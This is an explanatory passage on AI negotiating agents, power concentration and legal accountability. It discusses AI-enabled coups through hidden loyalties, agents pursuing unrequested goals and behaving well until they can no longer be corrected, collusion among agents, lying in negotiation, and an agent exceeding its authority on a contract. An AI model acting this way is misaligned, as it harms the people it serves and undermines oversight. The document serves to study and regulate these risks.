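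Easier communication removes some obstacles to a settlement, but even effortless communication does not guarantee one. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts the objection that with three or more affected parties, some group can always offer a different deal. This is the empty core problem from the earlier example of dividing 100. Coase replied that such examples had not changed his views. *Coasean Keep-away*, by Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, shows that bargaining can be costly even between a few parties who can communicate easily.

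Agents could also send a council more submissions than its officials can read. If the agents of 5,000 residents each sent ten submissions, an official who spent five minutes on each would need about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Shahidi and colleagues describe how AI-written applications overwhelm employers in the same way, and warn that one person could pose as many. The council might respond by requiring proof of identity, charging a fee or using its own agent to read the submissions. A fee would again discourage some people from taking part, and an agent that summarises objections would influence which of them councillors notice.

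Nobody has yet shown that agents spread power in a real town. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announces a large live experiment at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in California, and notes that most earlier experiments on cooperation between agents took place in synthetic environments.

### Could the owners of the best agents gain most?

If everyone can have an agent, the advantage may go to whoever has the best one. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to push prices down, because software costs almost nothing to copy. But if an agent performs better with more computing, the price of using it could rise when more is at stake. The developer might then spend 100,000 times as much on computing for the dispute as each resident does.

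The value of that advantage depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds one point to an agent's skill. The developer's agent is then five points better than a single resident's. But if the residents pool their 5,000, their joint agent is only 1.3 points behind, and the developer would have to spend 500 million to restore a five-point lead. Diminishing returns therefore favour large groups that manage to pool their money, though Olson thought pooling would be the hardest step for them. The developer may not need a large lead, however, because a slight advantage can be enough to win outright when a council must answer yes or no.

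A reader of Krier's essay objected on the Cosmos Institute's website that a world of contracts for everything might favour people with better agents, meaning the rich, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do. Krier's essay has a partial answer. He expects agents to become cheap and widely available, like phones, and suggests public vouchers for people who cannot afford one. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argued similarly in 2025 that citizens may not need the best agents to defend themselves, as long as good ones are cheap and many companies offer them.

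A cheap agent may still serve someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform provides to its customers. The platform's agent is easier to use but may steer people towards what suits the platform. Suppose the residents use a free agent from a property website that earns most of its money from developers. It could do every task they ask and still recommend settling too early. Lazar and Cuéllar worry more broadly that agents could mediate nearly everything people do online, which would give the companies that run them more control over users than platforms have now.

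In Project Deal, a small market, the stronger model got better prices, and people with the weaker one may not have noticed. Both effects could occur in private talks over a planning agreement, where one side also rarely learns what the other would have accepted. The size of the price gap is a much poorer guide to politics, because votes do not depend on wealth, councillors cannot legally sell theirs, and a losing party has opponents and journalists to help it find out what went wrong.

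Other features of politics could make a gap more damaging. Political decisions bind people who never took part in the bargaining, and people can't switch councils as easily as they can switch sellers. Winners can also change the rules. Someone who overpays by $2.45 for a lamp faces the same market next week, but a developer that wins one dispute might also get a shorter objection period for its next project.

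The main argument against this forecast is that the 5,000 residents can vote, so a council that wants to be re-elected can side with them however good the developer's agent is. But the developer may not have to satisfy most of the residents. Suppose the decision depends on one councillor, whose ward contains 400 of them. The developer could offer those 400 a park worth 2,000 to each, at a cost of 800,000, and still earn 5.2 million. The other 4,600 residents would lose a total of 9.2 million. Good agents could help the developer find this deal, but they could also help the excluded residents make the councillor a better offer.

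### When officials need fewer people

Easier bargaining matters less if leaders no longer have to bargain. Suppose a president can enforce a decree only if the army, the tax office and the courts all cooperate. Each can block the decree, so the president's Shapley–Shubik power index is one quarter. If machines that obey the president replace the soldiers and tax officials, only the courts can still refuse, and the president's index rises to one half. If such machines also replace the courts, the president no longer needs anyone else's cooperation.

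Lazar and Cuéllar note that a leader's orders now pass through people who can question, delay or refuse them. They warn that a leader could remove this check by staffing much of the administration or the armed forces with AI agents, which are built to carry out instructions. They do not estimate how likely this is.

Replacing many officials with copies of one model removes more protection against illegal orders than it may seem to. Suppose such an order needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or alerting the press. The chance that all 20 comply is about 36%. If 20 copies of one model replace them and all respond the same way, the chance is 95%, the same as if the order needed only one official.

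Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have needed many human collaborators, any of whom might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could reduce that need:

- A head of state could deploy military or government systems that are openly loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after other institutions had adopted it.
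- A small group, such as the leaders of an AI company, could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

These routes depend on systems that can replace people in jobs where refusing orders matters, including some physical jobs. Governments also adopt technology slowly and unevenly, and Albania's AI minister had little to do a year after its appointment. Rival parties, courts and army units might have capable systems of their own. Developers can also train models to refuse illegal orders, though Lazar and Cuéllar note that this carries its own risks. For instance, a model that can refuse orders might also refuse lawful ones.

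Automation could also strengthen honest government. Lazar and Cuéllar point out that a more effective bureaucracy can help citizens get what they voted for, and that agents could watch for officials who favour themselves or their friends. A planning office that handled every application by the same published criteria would leave less room for bribery, though this protection would depend on who could change the criteria and who would find out if they did.

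### Influence through gradual reliance

In the forecasts so far, people stay in control of the agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They give two reasons why governments and economies serve people reasonably well. People control them deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and both depend on people's work, taxes and obedience. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, governments will have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and content.

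Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens they hardly need to tax. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that halves those taxes costs it 30% of its revenue. If wage taxes supply only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost much of the leverage that strikes gave them between elections.

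In political negotiation, reliance on agents could grow through a series of reasonable choices. A council might use an agent because the developer it is negotiating with has one. It then hires fewer planners, because it seems wasteful to train people for work that machines will soon do. After some years, only another agent can check the first one's drafts. The councillors still vote, but on texts they could not have written and options they did not choose. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and well served but have little say, from the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs.

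Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for describing a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that every feedback in it makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also react against new technologies, and may do so before they arrive. People who expect to lose their influence could organise, strike or elect politicians who promise to limit AI. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, but answered that companies could weaken the resistance by using their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain, but he does not show that the opposition would win.

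*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people could deal with the problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to AI systems that share human goals might greatly improve on flawed human decision-makers. It also offers one critic's guess, with no calculation behind it, that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The podcast host Robert Wiblin objected that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the profits and need not become poorer. This answers the fear of poverty well, at least for people who own shares, but it does not show that they would keep their political influence.

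Faithful agents might slow the process, since people could ask their agents whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless. But companies and government agencies will run many of the agents, and an agent that serves a government agency perfectly may still help it ignore the public.

### Systems with aims of their own

AI systems might also gain influence by pursuing goals that their principals never gave them. Training might produce an agent whose goal differs slightly from the intended one, and the agent would find influence useful for almost any goal. It could win allies through skilled bargaining, for example by giving officials excellent terms in exchange for wider access. If it expected people to correct it, it would have reason to behave well until they no longer could.

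Krier doubts that a single AI will dominate, as many of these fears assume. He expects many kinds of specialised agents and thinks users will quickly abandon any that serve them badly. The experiments on collusion give his view some support, since models from different companies undercut one another as soon as they could gain by it. However, users can abandon a bad agent only if they can recognise it. Some models have also protected other models without being asked to, though this is not evidence of a shared political aim.

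This danger can grow alongside the danger of a coup, because a leader who uses AI systems to push aside soldiers and officials also removes the people who could have restrained those systems.

### What each forecast predicts for the zoning dispute

| Forecast | Likely course of the dispute | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Agents spread power | The residents quickly organise and block the plan, or win full compensation if the building is worth enough | Residents |
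| The best agents win | The developer satisfies the few people whose support it needs and leaves out the rest | The developer and perhaps its agent's supplier |
| Officials need fewer people | The mayor's system issues or refuses the permit, and no planner can delay it | The mayor |
| People come to rely on AI | Agents settle the terms, and councillors approve a text they cannot properly assess | Nobody by design, though the systems' habits shape the result |
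| AI systems pursue their own aims | The deal contains terms that serve the systems and that no principal requested | The AI systems |

If residents got better terms after they began using agents, especially in disputes where many people each had a little to lose, that would be evidence that power had spread. Researchers could test this by offering free agents in randomly chosen disputes and comparing the decisions with those in similar disputes where none were offered. An increase in objections from residents would not by itself show that power had spread, because agents can produce objections whether or not anyone acts on them.

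They could then vary the quality of the agents. If residents still did badly with a basic agent but did well with the developer's model, agent quality would be deciding the result. If giving residents the same model as the developer made no difference, the developer's advantage would more likely come from money, legal rights or contacts on the council.

Signs that officials need fewer people would appear inside the town hall, where planners now object to decisions, delay them, resign and leak. If these acts became rare as the mayor automated the office, while courts overturned more of its permits, the mayor would probably have escaped a check on his power. If objections and successful appeals both fell, that would suggest the office was making better decisions.

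A council could test for reliance on AI by secretly assigning one of two equally capable models to draft each compromise, giving both the same instructions and information. If the approved terms differed systematically between the two models, the choice of model would be affecting policy in a way no voter had chosen. The council could also ask its staff to handle a few cases without AI to see whether they still can. Neither test would show whether a bias came from an accident of training, the company that built the model, or a goal of the model's own. To narrow down the cause, researchers would have to check whether the same unrequested terms appeared when the model worked for opposing sides, and whether they disappeared when the model had evidence that it was being watched.

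## What rules could keep negotiating agents accountable?

A town council tells its AI agent to renew the contract for maintaining the street lights, on the best terms it can get, for no more than 100,000 a year. The supplier offers one year at 97,000, or five years at 92,000 a year with a fee of 92,000 for leaving early. The agent accepts the five-year deal. Its instructions did not mention the length of the contract, and every earlier contract had lasted one year. A year later, another company offers to do the work for 80,000 a year. Switching would save the council 48,000 over the remaining four years, which is less than the 92,000 fee for leaving.

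### Who has to honour the deal?

The law of agency protects principals from agents who exceed their instructions and protects other parties from principals who disown deals they regret. A human agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what her principal has told her, that the principal wants her to make the deal. She has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct gave the other side good reason to believe she was authorized to make it.

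Software fits this scheme badly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of US law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. Article 1984 of the French Civil Code likewise defines a mandate as a power that one person gives another. A tool has no legal duties of its own, so a court would ask what the council's officers wrote and what the supplier knew.

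Laws on electronic contracts fill part of the gap. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting would protect the council in some cases, though it binds nobody until a country adopts it. The supplier could not rely on the agent's acceptance if the council could not reasonably have expected that acceptance and the supplier knew or should have known that the council did not expect it. The supplier knew that earlier contracts had lasted one year, which helps the council. But a longer term in return for a lower price is an ordinary trade, so the council could easily lose.

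Courts and tribunals have already held organisations responsible for what their software does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program.

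Public bodies often get more protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the federal government takes the risk that the government's representative lacks authority. If a similar rule covered the council, the supplier might have no contract. That would save the council money this time, but careful suppliers would charge it more or refuse to deal with its agent.

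Agency law also relies on somebody being able to pay. A human agent who exceeds her authority may owe the other side damages, but an AI agent owns nothing, and its developer's terms of service may limit what the developer owes. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that when several agents cause harm together, the law should treat the system as one accountable entity, much as it treats a company. Victims would then not have to trace the fault to one agent, but they would be compensated only if the law also required the entity to hold money or insurance.

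### Loyalty to one side, fairness to the other

A human agent also owes loyalty to her principal. She may not take a secret commission from the other side or pass on what the principal told her in confidence. Conflict-of-interest rules generally stop a law firm from acting for both sides of a negotiation unless both give informed consent. An AI company can easily end up supplying the agents on both sides, and its design choices could then affect how the two sides divide the gains from a deal.

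An agent's loyalty to its user needs limits, and Anthropic has asked lawyers where to set them. The company is consulting law firms before it sends agents to bargain for its users, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the report, attributes it to two people familiar with the company's thinking. They said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent should judge other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious of them. The Swedish outlet Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* adds that Anthropic declined to comment.

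Lawyers have fairly precise rules about lying in negotiations. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side. But according to the official comment, people ordinarily don't treat statements about what price a client would accept as statements of material fact. In the bicycle sale, the seller's lawyer could say that her client would not go below 60 when the true limit was 40, but she could not invent a rival offer of 50. The same rule would permit much of the bluffing in bargaining experiments and forbid the false supplier quotes in Vending-Bench.

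A developer that adopts such a norm alone may lose customers to one that does not. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a principal often gains by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than she is, and that an AI agent's eagerness is easier to choose than a person's. Suppose that two reasonable agents split a surplus of 30 evenly, while a stubborn agent facing a reasonable one gets 22 and leaves it 8. Two stubborn agents reach a deal only 60% of the time, so each averages 9. A principal then does better with a stubborn agent whether the other side sends a reasonable one (22 instead of 15) or a stubborn one (9 instead of 8). Both principals therefore choose stubborn agents, and each averages 9 instead of the 15 they would get with reasonable ones.

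So far, the incentive to make agents ruthless seems weak. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to care also about whether everyone got a book they liked. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus produced a gain about six times as large. If these figures hold elsewhere, principals would lose little under a duty to consider others' interests. But the traders were colleagues swapping books, and the incentive could be much larger in a dispute over a building.

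For now, companies are writing the norms, a concern that *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) raises. Anthropic said in April that the legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet" (quoted by NDTV Profit). Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* likewise argues that such markets are closer than the legal sector is ready for. Contract and consumer law already apply, so Anthropic's statement is too strong if it means that no law does, but neither specifies how hard an agent may push.

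Legislatures are better placed than developers or law firms to set minimum duties on honesty, authority and liability, because neither group represents people like the tenant who faces a landlord's AI agent alone. Developers know best what their agents can do, but they have less reason to protect the people on the other side because the agents act for the developers' customers. Law firms know how to represent clients, but their norms developed for disputes in which both sides often have lawyers and a judge can step in. Legal duties would also apply to every company, so none would be at a disadvantage for being the only one to behave well. Professional bodies could fill in the detail for particular trades. Parliaments and councils should write their own rules on which agents may approach their members, because they suffer the consequences if those rules are poor.

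### Asking a person to approve

If a rule had required human approval, someone would have caught the five-year deal before it bound anyone. Under such a rule, the agent could negotiate freely but could not accept a deal. Lawyers already work this way, since the client decides whether to settle a case, and many councils require a named officer to sign large contracts.

Agents can produce more decisions than people have time to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. An officer with 40 contracts of 20 pages to approve would need almost 27 hours to read them at two minutes a page, so she will probably sign many of them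 unread.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. The company's coding tool therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews a whole plan before the agent acts on any of it. A negotiation is harder to plan because half the proposals come from the other side, but the council could approve ranges for price, length and exit fee in advance. Since nobody at the council thought of the contract's length, a second check should compare each draft with the instructions and show the officer only the terms missing from the instructions, which would take up two lines of text for the street lights.

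If the check applies only to contracts above 50,000, council staff may also try to avoid it by splitting one contract into several smaller ones. Procurement laws commonly forbid this, and a program could search for it.

The council can also approve a deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It would have to accept the whole deal, so it could not keep the price of 92,000 and drop the other four years. In US law, the council must also know the important facts to ratify a deal. But paying invoices can count as approval, so a council that learns of the five-year term in March and keeps paying until December may have ratified it without voting.

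### Who is on the other side?

Disclosure rules protect people who would behave differently if they knew they were dealing with a machine. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

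These duties leave gaps in negotiations. If the street-light supplier also used an agent, no person was interacting directly with the council's system. If a clerk pastes an agent's words into her own emails, the other side is corresponding with the clerk, even though the agent is doing the bargaining. In the US, California has since 2019 banned bots that hide what they are to deceive somebody about a sale or a vote in an election. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot they might mistake for a person. Neither law was written for two organisations that bargain with each other, or for an agent that lobbies a legislator about a bill. In such cases, the National Law Review recommends asking about any message that looks like AI guidance.

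Disclosing that an agent is a machine can also put it at a disadvantage. Diplomacy players who knew that a machine was present lied to Cicero more often than to one another. A principal who expects such treatment has a reason to hide that its agent is a machine, so a disclosure rule needs a penalty for breaking it.

A negotiator who knows that the other side is an AI still does not know whom it represents or what it may agree to. Anthropic has considered giving agents digitally signed documents that set out the user's instructions and the rules the agents must follow. Realtid compares these documents to a power of attorney. With such a document, the supplier could have seen that the council's agent had no clear permission to sign for five years, but it would also have seen the limit of 100,000.

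*Virtual Agent Economies* describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could use one to prove that it is authorized to pay 92,000 without revealing its upper limit. It should do so only for the final terms, because a supplier that could demand proofs for 94,000, then 96,000, then 98,000 would soon find the limit.

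The same paper proposes giving agents lasting digital identities and credentials that others can check. For example, a marketplace might sign a statement that an agent had completed 500 sales, and a later buyer could verify the signature. Regulators could withdraw the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might ban transactions with unregistered agents. Registration would make it easier to recognise and punish a cheat, such as a council that renames its agent after a betrayal.

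A register could still lead people to trust agents they shouldn't. The model behind an identity can change while the identity stays the same, so the agent that earned a good record may no longer be the one bargaining. Two dishonest companies can also certify each other's sales. A strict register could shut out small organisations that cannot afford to join.

### Lobbying by machine

Lobbying registers show the public who is trying to influence decisions and who pays for it, but most were designed around people who talk to officials. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. An employee who spends four hours of a 40-hour week supervising an agent that writes to all 535 members of Congress spends only 10% of her time on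 lobbying, so her company need not register if nobody else there lobbies. The United Kingdom's 2014 act covers only consultant lobbyists, and only communications they make "personally" to ministers and the most senior civil servants. The word "personally" may exclude messages that an agent writes and sends.

The European Union's Transparency Register is broader because it covers activities meant to influence policy, including organising grassroots campaigns. It would therefore better fit the earlier example of an agent that recruits 3,000 local associations to sign a letter. But none of the three systems records how many of a client's contacts came from an AI agent.

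An updated lobbying register could require paid campaigns to report the client, the number of officials and associations an agent contacted, and samples of the different messages it sent. The samples matter because an agent can give every legislator a different reason to support the same bill. A registration threshold based on messages or spending would be harder to avoid than one based on a person's working time.

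Such a rule could easily cover too much. A resident who asks an agent to help her write to her representative is exercising an ordinary political right and should not have to appear in the register. The rule could apply only where payment is involved, but a company could then pay for an agent and offer it free to residents who already agree with the company. The register would need to list such gifts as well.

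### Records that somebody can check

If the council and the supplier dispute the street-light contract, they will need a complete record of what each side proposed, which instructions the agent had and which model it ran on. The record would also help an auditor find errors that nobody has complained about, such as a supplier getting better terms from every council.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes tamper-proof records with three levels of oversight. Automated monitors watch transactions as they happen, a second automated system can freeze a suspicious one, and human experts decide the hardest cases. The aim is partly to prevent a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices. Politics rarely moves that fast, so a parliament could get much of the benefit from a waiting period between an agent's draft and the vote.

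To audit the agent, the council could return it to the moment before it accepted and run the rest of the negotiation a hundred times, which is impossible with a human negotiator. If the agent signs for five years in 3 runs, the council was unlucky, but if it does so in 90, the instructions or the model are at fault. This works only if the developer keeps the old model available, so the contract with the developer should require this.

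A transcript records what an agent wrote, which may not reveal what caused its choice. It can also help opponents. A supplier who reads last year's negotiation will learn what terms the council was willing to accept, and party leaders may stop entering their honest limits into any system whose records could leak. An independent auditor could see the full records immediately, and the public could see them after the contract ends or the coalition dissolves.

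### High prices without an agreement

Competition law protects buyers from sellers who agree not to compete. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement, while Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers coordinated practices. When agents email one another about a minimum price, as they did in Vending-Bench Arena, the emails give lawyers a familiar kind of evidence. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies that knew of a message limiting discounts on their shared booking system could be presumed to have gone along with it, unless they distanced themselves from it or reported it. A company whose agent receives such an email might face the same presumption, although a court would have to decide whether the company knew what its agent had read.

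It is harder to hold agents accountable when they keep prices high without communicating, as independent agents did in pricing experiments. The law generally allows a seller to watch a rival's prices and respond. Hadfield and Koh add that a developer could get rich by selling agents that are good at keeping prices up. Each seller would buy the agent because it earns more, without making any agreement with the others.

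New laws target shared pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and has made such cases easier to bring. In 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose agents run on different models and separately learn to avoid price cuts.

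A regulator could instead test the agents in a simulation, using the forced price cut described earlier. A marketplace can also weaken the incentive to keep prices high by ranking sellers that have cut their prices above those that haven't. A ban on high prices would be much less precise, since prices also rise together when everyone's costs go up.

None of this applies directly to a legislature. Three parties that agree to vote together against a fourth are doing what coalitions normally do, and no competition authority can object. Accountability there has to come from public votes and elections.

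### Better agents for people with less money

If stronger agents win better terms, governments could narrow the gap by providing capable agents to people who lack them. A city could offer one to its tenants, much as legal aid offers a lawyer to people who cannot afford one. According to Realtid, Michelle Vaccaro told the Financial Times that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who have never been able to pay for it, but not if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

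A publicly funded agent is vulnerable when the opponent is the government that pays for it. Residents who fight their council over a building need an agent that the council can't instruct, whose records it can't read, and whose budget it can't cut in retaliation. An independent legal aid board is a better model for this service than a city department. The service would also need upgrades as landlords buy newer AI models.

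*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes changing the market as well as the agents. It suggests auctions in which every user's agent gets the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result is fair if it passes his envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose a choir and a running club each get 100 tokens to bid for the town hall and the sports field on Saturdays. The choir values the hall at 70 and the field at 30, while the club values the hall at 40 and the field at 60. If each venue costs 50, the choir takes the hall, the club takes the field, and neither group would want to swap.

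The paper concedes that a better agent may still bid more cleverly and that people without agents would be left out. It also accepts a version of the test that requires only the agents, not their users, to be free of envy. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because an agent that has misunderstood what the club wants may record no envy even though the members would gladly trade places with the choir.

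A special currency would also partly separate the agents' market from the ordinary economy, so that a crash in one need not spread to the other. The paper recommends first testing such designs in small supervised pilots, such as sharing out water in one farming district. Auctions suit resources that people can use separately, but they are much less suited to taxes or zoning rules, because the losers have to live under the same rule as the winners.

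### Testing agents before release

Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for a client. The researchers suggested that agents might need similar requirements, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. Hadfield and Koh note that few tests so far measure how agents behave among other agents. Some developers do study agents in groups. Anthropic, for instance, directed swarms of agents to build a text-based game together, but those agents shared a goal and had nothing to bargain over.

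Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains why testing one agent at a time is not enough. Besides miscoordination and conflict, they describe a third way in which groups of agents fail, collusion, where the agents cooperate against somebody else's interests. They list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Each has a plausible counterpart in negotiation:

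| Risk factor | What it could look like in negotiation | Rule that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A supplier's agent knows its costs and the council's agent does not | Audits of costs in public contracts |
| Network effects | One faulty update changes the deals of a thousand councils | Registration of model versions |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep the agents that win, including those that lie | Common duties of honesty |
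| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's prices faster than people can follow | Automatic holds |
| Commitment and trust problems | Parties reject a good deal because they doubt each other's promises | Lasting identities |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents pursues an aim that nobody gave any of them | Tests and liability for groups |
| Multi-agent security | One agent hides instructions in its messages to another | Simulated attacks before release |

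A useful test would therefore begin with one agent and its principal, and then add opponents, allies and outsiders. It would measure:

- how often the agent accepts terms that its instructions do not cover, and how often it interrupts its principal needlessly;
- how well its ranking of possible deals matches the principal's;
- its average result with failed talks included, and its worst results;
- whether it finds a coalition that benefits every member, and what that coalition costs the people left out;
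- how often it lies and breaks promises, both when it has evidence of being watched and when it has none;
- whether it resists hidden instructions, and whether it joins cartels with copies of itself or with other companies' models.

To judge political risk, researchers would also have to test people who use the agent. They could randomly give the agent to some teams in a mock legislature and compare how often teams with and without it pass their bills. If inexperienced teams gained a large advantage, that would suggest the agent can replace a party whip's contacts and knowledge, whereas a large advantage only for experienced teams would suggest it adds to the power of people who already have some.

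A tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a breach to be 95% confident that an agent exceeds its authority less than once in 1,000 negotiations. An agent that passed could still exceed its authority in nearly 1,000 of every million contracts it signed. The trials also have to resemble the agent's real work. Opponents will look for weaknesses that the testers missed, so a developer would have to repeat the test after release and whenever it changed the model.
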